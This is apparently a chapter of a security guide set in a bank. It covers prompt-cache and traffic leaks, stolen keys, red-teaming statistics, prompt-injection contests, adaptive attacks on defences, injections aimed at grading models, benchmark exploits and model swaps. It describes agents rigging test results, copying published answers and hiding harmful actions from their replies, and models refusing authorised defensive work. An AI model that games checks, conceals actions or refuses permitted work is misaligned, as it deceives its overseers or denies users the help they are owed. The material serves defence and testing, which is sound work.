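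*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. A "victim" account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. An "attacker" account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%, and the researchers compared its response time with that of a completely new prompt. They collected 250 timings of each kind and counted a difference only if the chance of a false alarm was below one in 100 million.

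The researchers detected caching at eight providers, and at seven of them unrelated customers shared a cache. At least five providers made changes, such as separating organisations' caches, after the researchers reported their findings. OpenAI's customers had shared a cache only when using a model that turns text into lists of numbers, and OpenAI fixed this. The timings also revealed that model's basic design, which OpenAI hadn't published.

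The leak mainly lets attackers confirm a guess. An attacker with a copy of a confidential contract could check whether another customer had recently submitted it, but would struggle to read a contract they didn't already have. Gu and colleagues tried to extract unknown prompts one token at a time and failed, because they couldn't reliably detect a single extra matching token and because each test added their own guess to the cache, which spoiled later tests.

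Separate caches can fail to keep customers apart when their requests go through an intermediary. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found that all three kept accounts apart when contacted directly. But all three shared caches between users of OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many providers under its own credentials. To a provider, all those users look like one customer. At Groq, every test prompt that should have been private to another account produced a cache hit, compared with 4.8% of such prompts at OpenAI.

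At Groq and OpenAI, Fahey didn't need timing because the response included the number of tokens that came from the cache, so disguising the delay wouldn't have helped there. The leak disappeared when each user supplied their own provider key. OpenRouter acknowledged his report and asked to see his code, but he received no reply after inviting its staff to view it. Fahey also wrongly credits the earlier audit with recovering prompts token by token.

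### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper on the network can learn something from a chatbot's answers without an account or a key. Chatbots usually stream text a few tokens at a time. Encryption hides the words, but the eavesdropper can still see when each piece arrives and its encrypted size, which differs from the original size only by a small constant.

Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested in *Whisper Leak* whether these patterns reveal a conversation's topic. They sent each of 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version 100 times and mixing in up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They recorded the encrypted traffic and trained classifiers on it to identify the answers about money laundering. For 17 models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations found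 with the share of alerts that were correct. Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models leaked less.

They also projected the results to a network with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one on the target topic. For 17 models, the projected attack caught 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. The absence of false alarms seems too confident a projection, because even if a classifier wrongly flagged none of 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could be about one in 3,900. At that rate, an eavesdropper would get two or three false alerts for every target conversation on the network, and would catch at most a fifth of the target conversations. The leak is real, but the data can't establish that it would be precise enough for mass surveillance.

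McDonald and Bar Or tested adding random padding, sending tokens in larger batches, and inserting dummy packets. Each weakened the attack, but none stopped it. Padding uses more bandwidth, and batching makes text appear in bursts. Some providers have introduced initial countermeasures.

### Stolen keys and inflated bills

A service key identifies the account a provider should charge. A thief who has one, perhaps from malware like that in LiteLLM, can use it or resell access to it. The reseller runs a server that forwards buyers' requests under stolen keys, switching to another key when an owner cancels one. Buyers pay less than the official price or get access from a country the provider doesn't serve, while the provider bills the key's owner. The reseller can also read everything buyers send.

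This trade overlaps with distillation. According to ClawBeat, the campaigns against Claude used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained keys, and some labs bought users' transcripts from resellers. Martindale considers buying transcripts harder to stop than direct attacks. The provider may see only the original users' requests and none from the lab that trains on the transcripts.

An attacker can also run up the bank's bill without a key. If the bank offers a public chatbot and pays a provider per token, anyone can send very long messages and ask for very long answers. Suppose the provider charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. An ordinary question with 1,000 tokens in and 300 out costs $0.0075. A request with 100,000 tokens in and 8,000 out costs $0.42, or 56 times as much. One such request every second would cost the bank about $36,000 a day.

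A limit on the number of requests is a poor defence here because it treats both requests alike. The bank should limit tokens or spending for each user. A cap on the whole account is also worth having, but it lets an attacker shut down the chatbot by using up the day's budget. The bank could give each application its own key and cap, so that an attack on the chatbot doesn't stop the fraud investigators' tools.

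The testers can create a key with a very small budget, use it from an unfamiliar network and see how long the bank takes to cancel it. They might also leave a key with no spending rights in a code repository and set an alert for any attempt to use it.

### What the defences cost honest users

| Attack | Access it needs | Control that fails | Repair | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting a small model | A few dozen queries | The service returns precise probabilities | Return labels or coarse scores | Customers can't choose their own cut-off |
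| Extracting a last layer | Millions of queries | Customers can combine biases with probabilities | Forbid the combination | Less control over output |
| Distillation | Many accounts, or bought transcripts | The provider checks each account separately | Verify customers and look for linked accounts | Identity checks and mistaken suspensions |
| Recovering training data | Queries, and sometimes candidate records | The model memorises individual records | Remove duplicates and limit each record's influence | Lower accuracy on rare cases |
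| Cache timing | An account and a guess at the text | Customers share a cache | Separate the caches | Fewer fast, discounted answers |
| Traffic analysis | A view of the victim's connection | Encryption leaves sizes and timing visible | Pad and batch the stream | More data and less smooth text |
| Using a stolen key | The key | The key works anywhere, with no spending limit | Restrict addresses and cap spending | Interruptions when a limit is too low |

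Rate limits work best against attacks that need many queries from one account. They don't stop the ring, which needs three queries. They could slow the extraction of a language model's last layer, but an attacker with thousands of accounts can stay below any reasonable limit on each.

The provider then has to compare requests across accounts. Carlini and colleagues warn that pooling all customers' queries for this purpose creates serious privacy risks. The pool would be a valuable target for an intruder. Also, a researcher who sends thousands of systematic test questions may look much like someone distilling the model. The provider can make the pool less valuable to intruders by deleting the text of queries sooner than the counts and account links, but it will then have less evidence for deciding whether a suspicious customer is honest.

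Separating caches is easier. Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to preserve much of the benefit of caching, since unrelated customers rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. A gateway may lose more because many of its users could send the same popular instructions. Fahey suggests that gateways pass on an identifier for each user so providers can keep a separate cache for each.

The bank could show shops the fraud score as one of three bands (low, medium or high risk) and reserve exact probabilities for its own investigators. The ring could still find the limits by searching for the boundary between two bands, as it did for the line between "approve" and "block". The bank could also watch for one shop submitting payments that differ only slightly in amount, and put some payments below the limit through a second check that the shop can't query. Some honest payments would take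 longer, but knowing the model's limits would no longer guarantee that a fraudulent payment gets through.

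## Testing how a trained model behaves under attack

Model red-teaming tests how well a finished model holds up against attackers who have learned its limits and want to exploit them, such as a fraud ring. Suppose the bank now runs an AI assistant alongside its fraud model. The assistant is a language model that reads customers' emails about blocked payments, looks up their accounts, and can release a payment when a fraud investigator asks it to.

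### What testers try to make a model do

The fraud model is a classifier, so the obvious attack is evasion, changing an input until the classifier misjudges it. Criminals seem able to do this without access to the model's weights. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account by Microsoft's AI red team, describes a study of 100 web pages that had apparently fooled a phishing detector. The attackers used simple edits, such as cropping or stretching a logo.

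A user can also persuade a language model to give help that its developer forbids, such as writing malware, which is called a jailbreak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injection by who the victim is. The user works against the developer in a jailbreak, while an outsider usually works against the user in a prompt injection. The outsider can type the injected text into a chat (direct injection) or hide it in an email, web page or file that the model will read (indirect injection).

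Prompt injection matters most for agents, because they can take actions based on the injected text. A chatbot that follows a hidden instruction writes a misleading answer, but the bank's assistant might release a fraudulent payment.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that defenders may only be able to make prompt injection rarer or less damaging, not eliminate it, because language models don't inherently distinguish data from instructions (Help Net Security, *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*, 2026). Bullwinkel and colleagues are a little more hopeful, comparing it to the buffer overflow, a memory flaw that was common in the early 2000s and that better design has since largely contained, though not eliminated.

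### Running a test

The testers first need a definition of a violation. "The assistant releases a payment that the investigator didn't ask it to release" is a good one, because a program can check it against the log. Forbidden help is harder to define. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reread 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study and found that one was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and seven were borderline. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in that category against two OpenAI models, but those rates are much less alarming given that answering most of the prompts wouldn't clearly break the policy.

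Next, the bank decides what access to assume the attacker has. A real fraudster could send the assistant an email but probably couldn't see its instructions or its other messages. It's still sensible to tell the testers how the defences work, because a determined attacker may find out and because the testers would otherwise spend most of their time guessing.

The testers then create attacks, by hand or with software, and grade the results. For an agent, a program can check whether the forbidden action happened. Judging a written answer usually takes a person or another language model. If a model does the grading, people should check a sample of its decisions before relying on the totals.

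As in the wider exercise, the retest should include new attacks as well as the old ones, since a repair can easily block only the exact wording of an attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. Two automated tools attacked the same small model, and the researchers retrained a separate copy on each tool's successful attacks. One tool had found 7,132 and the other 4,282. When the researchers tried three unfamiliar attacks, the copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The most effective attack hijacked it on 19 of 40 tasks, while the other copy's worst result was 11 of 40.

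The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. A tool that finds a successful trick tends to reuse it with different wording, so training on thousands of attacks may expose the model to only a few techniques. Forty tasks are too few to be conclusive, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. A team that reports thousands of successful attacks should also report how many distinct techniques they represent.

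### Attack success rate and repeated attempts

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, but a real attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. An attacker who makes k attempts then succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each email independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, a fraudster who sends 100 has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. A low success rate per email therefore offers little protection against repeated attempts.

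Researchers sometimes compare jailbreak success rates without allowing for the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported 89% success for its own jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new jailbreak counted as successful if any of 392 answers to a request was harmful, while the older one got only one answer per request. A jailbreak that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its randomness set high, and got at least one answer that counted as harmful for 83% of the prompts. The original study's best jailbreak had scored 88% on that model, with a slightly different grader.

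The independence assumption can also make an attacker's chances look too high. An average attack success rate of 1% could mean that every attempt has a 1% chance of success, or that attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never in the rest. An attacker who makes 100 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario has a 63% chance of success in the first case and a 1% chance in the second. Real models seem to fall in between. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), a second-hand report, gives Claude Opus 5 a 0.2% chance of falling to one injection and a 2.0% chance over 15, compared with about 3% if the attempts were independent. Testers should therefore measure the rate over several attempts directly and report it for each scenario.

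Attacks may still succeed even if every attempt in a test fails. Suppose the bank's testers make 300 attempts and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%, and at 1% a fraudster who sends 100 emails would probably succeed at least once. To be 95% confident that 100 attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing any success, the testers would need about 5,840 attempts, all of them failures. Even then, the result would apply only to attacks like the ones they tried.

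### When the grader is wrong

Errors in grading can change a rate as much as the attacks do. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is

tα + f(1 − α)

Suppose 1% of 10,000 attacks succeed, and the grader recognises 90% of the successes but wrongly marks 2% of the failures as successes. It would report 90 real successes and 198 false ones, for a measured success rate of 2.9%. Reviewers can check all 288 and remove the false ones fairly quickly. The ten successes the grader missed are much harder to find, because they are scattered among 9,712 attempts marked as failures. A random sample of 300 of those would most likely contain none.

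The grader's errors may also differ between models, which makes comparisons unfair. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true rate of 50% and the grader is 80% accurate on both, yet one model scores 60% and the other 46%. In a real case they cite, graders often mistook a safe way that Claude 2.1 responded for a harmful one.

An automated attack that is rewarded whenever the grader reports a success may learn to fool the grader instead of the model. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand. A program that checks a log of the assistant's actions is harder to fool, provided nobody has tampered with the log.

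### Scale's cyber-misuse test and the cost of refusing

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test by Scale AI, a company that evaluates models for their developers. In September 2026, Scale sent six models 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another language model graded the answers. An answer counted as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

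The worst model, whose weights are public, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. The gap between the worst model and the best two is too large for ordinary grading errors to explain. The exact percentages are less informative, because nobody knows how closely the prompts resemble real attackers' requests. Each prompt was also a single message, whereas Oathout and colleagues warn that attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces.

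Scale's method of rating severity is more careful than reporting a single percentage. Graders score the request before seeing the answer, because a dangerous answer makes an innocent question look suspicious. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. A working scanner for security flaws is rated medium if the user wanted to check their own code and critical if the user named a victim.

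The method also counts wrongful refusals as failures. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, and most people who ask for cybersecurity help are developers, students or defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale, studied 2,390 real examples from a college cyber-defence competition and found that models tend to refuse authorised defensive work when its wording resembles an attack.

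A user's explanation doesn't prove that a request is legitimate, since anyone can claim to be a security tester. In Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, experts labelled prompts by their technical content and ignored the stated intent. They also wrote pairs of similar-looking prompts that might deserve different decisions. These pairs help testers identify a model that merely reacts to alarming words, because it will treat both prompts alike.

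Defences against prompt injection can also block legitimate work. In the experiment on repeated attacks, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections of one type than the researchers' own defence did. But it discarded whole emails and documents, so the agent completed only 16.19% of the users' real tasks. The bank's testers should send the assistant plenty of ordinary emails as well as malicious ones, and count how many of the ordinary ones it handles properly.

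### The public contests for attacking agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, and sponsored by AISI and several AI developers. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools, such as a medical assistant that must not reveal another patient's records. They hid the models' names to discourage contestants from favouring particular models. Automated graders judged each submission, and contestants could appeal to human experts.

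Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts and caused more than 62,000 policy violations. Every model failed repeatedly. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. An agent that resists attacks from its own user may therefore still follow malicious instructions in a document.

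These percentages are shares of user sessions. The contest's overall rate was 12.7% by that measure, but dividing the violations by the attempts gives 3.4%. Rates from two tests can be compared directly only if both tests count the same thing.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single attack caused violations in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks caused violations in nearly all scenarios for most models. An amateur starting from nothing would do worse, because these attacks had already worked on at least one model, but real attackers can also copy successful attacks.

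*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest, limited to indirect injections, in which contestants had to make an agent take a harmful action without revealing it in its reply. In one example, an agent marks an email about an urgent deadline as read, then leaves it out of its summary. In most scenarios, a program checked that the harmful action had occurred, and a language model checked that the agent's reply showed no sign of it. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

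Despite the 0.5% figure, contestants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, or 35%. The attacks that beat it also worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, so an attacker might benefit from developing attacks on the strongest model available.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper limit on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn. Contestants could read the conversation before writing their injection, and they knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker seldom has either advantage. However, contestants got only one turn per attempt, and a real attacker may be able to adapt to the agent's replies.

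Gray Swan now publishes results on newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how likely at least one of 15 indirect injections was to succeed against models in Gray Swan's December 2026 tracker. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3%, and NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Gray Swan (2026) says it funds these public tests itself and keeps editorial control. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers and built 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, but Nemotron's last place is some reassurance that the partnership didn't bias the results in NVIDIA's favor.

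### Defences that fail when attackers adapt

Many published defences looked very effective because their inventors tested them on fixed lists of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, chose 12 of these defences and designed attacks for each one. Software proposed an attack and used the result to improve the next attempt. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

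| Type of defence | How it is supposed to work | Result against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions remind the model of its real task | Above 95% success for all three defences |
| Training on known attacks | The model learns to resist similar ones | 96% to 100% success |
| Filtering | A separate classifier blocks suspicious text | Above 90% success for three filters, 71% for the fourth |
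| Secret checks | A hidden test reveals whether the input has changed the model's behaviour | One defence bypassed in every case, 76% success against the other |

Two of the prompting defences had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's standard attacks. The rate in the last row rose from 76% to 95% when the attacker knew how the defence worked, which is a good reason to give testers the design.

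The study assumed attackers with plenty of computing power. It tested whether each defence could fail and did not try to measure the resources needed to break it. An ordinary fraudster may give up much sooner. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. But the bank shouldn't accept a supplier's claim of a near-zero attack success rate without asking whether anyone designed attacks specifically for that product.

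The study also gives a reason not to rely on automated tests alone. The search software succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. With image classifiers, by contrast, algorithms that needed little computation had for years found weaknesses far better than people could.

### Microsoft's lessons and the case for automation

Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from that work, several of which concern the role of people. A benchmark can measure only the harms its designers already know about, whereas a human tester may notice a new one. Language models can grade simple outputs, but Microsoft needed specialists to judge answers in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. People also have to decide which harms matter in a particular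 product. The same model could write stories in one product and summarise patients' records in another, and the two uses need different tests.

Microsoft's AI red team built PyRIT, a tool that automatically generates and grades attacks, because it had too many products to test by hand. Automation also makes repeated testing practical, which is the only way to estimate how often an unpredictable model fails. A bank would not pay people to write 5,840 emails for such a test.

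The case for automation has become stronger since then. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. In a copy of Gray Swan's indirect injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it hadn't trained on, while people had succeeded in only a small share. It also attacked an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, and got the agent to cut prices and cancel another customer's order. Skilled human attackers may also be getting scarcer. In Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026), Gray Swan's chief executive says that fewer people are able and willing to attack agents than chatbots, because the work has become more technical.

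OpenAI trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, and only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. But in the comparison that The Space Lab reports, there was a 20.0% chance that at least one of 15 indirect injections from Gray Swan's collection would succeed against the same model. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 1.5% chance of success, roughly 30 times the rate for GPT-Red's direct injections. The comparison is rough because indirect injections may be harder to resist, but it suggests that a model's resistance to attacks from the system used in its training is a poor guide to its resistance to other attacks.

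The bank could sensibly have people choose the goals and invent the first attacks, and use software to vary and repeat them. People should then examine the successful attacks for new techniques. Microsoft is still adding people. In July, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) announced an alliance with universities, outside researchers and regional experts.

### Testing the whole application

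Most of these rates describe a model tested mostly on its own, but customers and attackers use an application with filters, tools, databases and permissions. The application can be safer than the model. The Space Lab reports that attacks on Opus 5 in a web browser succeeded 3.70% of the time without added safeguards, and in none of 129 scenarios with them. By the earlier calculation, the true rate with safeguards could still be about 2.3%.

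An application can also be less secure than its model. Microsoft's team examined a video-processing service and found that an outdated component let an attacker send requests to internal systems. Testing the model alone would have missed this. In another operation, the team obtained private user data by combining several prompt injections with an application's ability to run code. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend testing with simple attacks on the whole system over elaborate ones on the model, because real attackers are more likely to use the simple ones.

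The length of a conversation affects how often a model fails under attack. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes Cisco's comparison of single messages with longer conversations. GPT-5.4 failed on 2.7% of single messages and in 24.7% of conversations. Amazon's Nova Micro failed less often in conversations, with a rate of 30.9% compared with 64.9% for single messages. Cisco held fewer than 100 conversations per model on average, so small differences between models mean little, but these shifts are large. If an application allows longer conversations, a test with single messages may rank models in the wrong order.

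According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan's latest contest targets production agent harnesses, the software that gives a commercial agent its tools and manages its work.

The bank's testers can send the same malicious emails to the bare model, to the model with its filter, and through the real mail system to a replica of the complete assistant. If the attacks succeed only on the bare model, the filter is stopping them, and the bank should test it against attackers who know about it. The bank should also limit what a successful injection can do, for example by requiring the investigator to confirm each release. The confirmation screen should take the payment details from the bank's records, because a compromised assistant could write an innocent-looking summary.

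## Attacks on the evaluation stage

A bank releases a new model because it did well in tests, so an attacker who can change the test results can get a model released without improving it. Patel and colleagues describe an approval step before release that combines automated tests with manual review. The reviewers get most of what they know about the model from the evaluation stage.

After the bank trains a new version of its fraud model, the evaluation harness loads it and runs it on test payments. A grader compares the model's answers with the correct ones. The harness saves the resulting score, and the approval gate compares it with a pass mark. Each of these steps can fail in a different way.

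| Point | Access it needs | Control that fails | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The ability to supply a model or its code | The harness runs untrusted code where it keeps scores | Run the model on an isolated machine and score it on another |
| Test data | Write access to training data, or a model that can look things up | The answers reach the model | Test on newer data and keep the answers elsewhere |
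| Grader | Influence over the model's answers | The grader follows instructions in the text it grades | Check actions with a program where possible |
| Score store | An account that can write scores | The training job can write its own test score | Let only the harness write, and keep the individual results |
| Approval gate | An account that can submit models | The gate allows unlimited attempts | Count every attempt |
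| Release | Write access to model storage | The approval doesn't identify the file's contents | Compare fingerprints before loading |

### Harnesses that run the candidate's code

An evaluation harness has to load a model before testing it, and some models run code as they load. The evaluation machine is often the first at a company to open a model from outside. The US National Vulnerability Database entry on the LightGlue flaw lists evaluation machines among those at high risk. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) notes that a model's download count or a site's reputation can lead people to overlook warnings or turn off protections. Evaluators may be especially prone to this because their job is to load unfamiliar models.

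Coding agents create another route of attack because the harness has to run the code they write. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, asks an agent to fix a bug in real software and then runs the software's tests. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) shows that an agent can pass almost every task by adding a nine-line file that changes each test's reported result. The attack works because the harness restores the official test files before testing but leaves files the agent has added, and it trusts results from the container where the agent's code ran.

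Wang and colleagues built a tool, BenchJack, that directs an AI coding agent to look for such faults. BenchJack maps how a benchmark produces its scores, checks the design for eight known classes of flaw, then builds an attack and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. The attack may use only information and actions available to a model under test. On nine of ten popular benchmarks, BenchJack got near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. It reported 219 flaws. The attacks most often worked because the agent under test shared an environment with the scorer, or because the scorer relied on output that the agent could alter.

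The near-perfect scores are strong evidence because BenchJack ran the attacks. The count of 219 flaws is weaker evidence because an AI agent produced it and many of the flaws affect only one task. Neither figure measures how many published scores are wrong, but some are. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developer claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the software's change history. If it would otherwise have failed those tasks, its real score was about 61%.

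One round of repairs blocked nearly all the original attacks, but BenchJack then found new ones. After that round, the share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Further rounds on those four brought the share below 10%, and to zero on two of them. The four already separated the agent from the scorer well. Benchmarks that ran both in the same process needed a redesign because patching was not enough.

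The bank's testers can begin with a much simpler test, submitting an empty answer or a model that gives every payment the same score. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a benchmark that gave full marks to an empty submission.

### Leaked test answers

A model can also pass because its training data includes test examples. Suppose the bank requires its fraud model to catch 90% of the fraudulent test payments, and the new version catches 80% of fraudulent payments it wasn't trained on. If half of the fraudulent test payments are also in its training data and the model has memorised them, it will catch all of that half and 80% of the rest, for a score of 90%.

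An attacker could copy test payments into the training data, though this probably happens more often by accident. Comparing hashes of individual records would find exact copies but miss near-duplicates. Testing on payments made after the training data ends is safer.

Agents can look up answers during the test. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes agents taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. After processing about 30 million tokens, they began to recognise the test and searched for its specification.

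Shao and colleagues looked for shortcuts of this kind in the records of 2,385 agent runs on 15 benchmarks. They counted a run only if the records connected the shortcut to the credited result, so an agent that opened a hidden answer file without using it didn't count. They found 431 misleading runs, or 18%, but 331 of those came from one benchmark, Frontier Science, where agents mostly found the research paper behind a question and copied its solution. For five other benchmarks, they had preselected suspicious runs. The 18% is therefore a poor estimate of how common the problem is.

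Searching for published answers can have a large effect on scores. On Frontier Science, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 out of 1, compared with 0.403 for the others. The score is misleading because the benchmark is meant to measure independent reasoning. The agents didn't necessarily break a rule by searching, and an employer might welcome an assistant that finds published answers.

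Some shortcuts look like good programming. In one test that Shao and colleagues studied, the harness warmed up the machine with the same inputs it later used to time an algorithm. The agent stored its results during the warm-up, so the harness timed only the lookups. Someone reading the agent's code would see an ordinary technique unless they also knew how the harness takes its measurements.

### Answers that influence the grader

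A short program can grade the fraud model, but the bank may use another language model to grade its AI assistant's written answers. That grader reads each answer as part of its prompt, so an answer can contain a prompt injection. A supplier competing for the bank's contract might care much more about the assistant's grades than a fraudster would, and could train its model to add injections to its answers.

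Most of the clearest experiments concern school and university work. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), researchers added one sentence demanding full marks to the end of each essay. This raised marks by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale. The grading prompt had no protection against such instructions.

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, tested five language models as graders on 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions. They attacked the graders with handwritten instructions, instructions that another model had refined using the scores, and a long series of invented examples in which every answer got full marks. On average, the attacks raised the score 56.9% of the time.

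That figure counts any rise in the mark, however small, including rises that happen by chance because a grader's marks vary from run to run. It therefore overstates how often an attack would turn a fail into a pass. It is also an average across graders whose results differed widely. Handwritten instructions always worked on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, but less than 10% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The invented examples were much more effective against Claude.

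Warning the grader about injected instructions helped, but attacks on most models still succeeded more than 30% of the time. A separate filter worked better but missed more than a fifth of the attacks that used invented examples.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey by Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), reports that the best defence in one study was to use committees of seven different models. These cut attack success rates to between 10% and 19% but required seven times as many gradings. The survey also describes graders that passed a single punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase in up to 80% to 90% of cases.

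An attacker who can edit the grader's marking instructions can change its scores without influencing the answers. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an experiment in which small edits reduced a grader's accuracy in judging harmlessness by up to 27.9%, though it still did well on the standard checks. Independent evaluators rated the edited instructions more highly than the originals. The bank should therefore have a second person approve any change to the marking instructions, then rerun the grader on answers from real banking work that its own staff have marked by hand. A grader can pass a general check and still misjudge the cases that matter to the bank.

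### Editable scores and repeated attempts

Many teams record test scores in the same experiment tracker that holds their training results. The training job needs write access to the tracker, so anyone who steals the job's key may be able to write test scores too. An attacker with that access could change a score from 88% to 92% without knowing anything about machine learning. Only the evaluation harness's account should be able to write test scores, and nobody should be able to edit them afterwards.

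The bank should also keep the result for each test payment. Shao and colleagues recommend retaining the raw logs, the grader's output and a hash of whatever the model submitted, so that others can retrace a score. If an attacker changes only the total, the individual results won't add up to it. If the attacker changes 400 of 10,000 individual results from wrong to right, rerunning 100 payments chosen at random will expose at least one change with probability 1 − 0.96^100, or about 98%. Rerunning works for the fraud model because it gives the same answer every time. The assistant's answers vary, so a mismatch would be weaker evidence of tampering.

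A gate that allows repeated attempts can approve a bad model even if nobody tampers with the scores. Suppose the assistant must handle at least 90% of 500 test conversations correctly. If it handles 88% correctly on average, it has about a 9% chance of passing by luck. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is just over 60%. The gate should record every attempt and show the failures to the reviewer.

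Detailed feedback makes repeated attempts more dangerous, because a model can use it to work out the hidden answers. Shao and colleagues cite a case from another benchmark, EdgeBench, in which exploiting the feedback inflated a score by 0.835.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Even with a secure harness and honest scores, the test inputs may not contain a backdoor's trigger. Suppose each test payment contains it with probability one in a million, independently of the others. The probability that 10,000 payments include it at least once is

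1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995

or about 1%. For a 95% chance, the bank would need about 3 million test payments.

The real chance of noticing the backdoor is even lower, because the trigger makes the fraud model approve a payment, and approving an honest payment reveals nothing. If one test payment in 100 is fraudulent, the chance that the test includes a fraudulent payment with the trigger is only about 0.01%. Even then, the bank would see one more missed fraud among many. An attacker can also choose a long random code that no past payment contains, so testing on more past payments won't expose the backdoor. The bank then has to rely on backdoor scanners and its limits on large payments.

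### Replacing a model between test and release

IBM's testers replaced a registered model by writing to its storage. An attacker could do the same after the bank has finished testing, so that the bank releases a model nobody has tested. The bank can prevent this by tying its approval to a hash of the file:

1. The harness copies the model to storage that no other account can write to, calculates the copy's hash, and tests that copy.
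2. The harness saves the hash with the score, along with hashes of the test data and of the harness's own code.
3. The reviewer approves the record and signs it with a key that the training accounts can't reach.
4. The production server calculates the hash of the file it is about to load, and refuses the file if the hash differs from the signed one.

If an attacker changes the file after the first step, the last step will detect the change, because there is no known practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. The harness needs a private copy because if it hashed the file in shared storage and then read it again for the test, an attacker could swap the file between the two reads.

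Teams can break this link by accident. After testing, engineers often compress or convert a model to make it run faster, which produces a new file with a new hash. The bank should convert the model first and test the converted file. If staff instead get used to approving mismatched hashes, the check will soon be useless.

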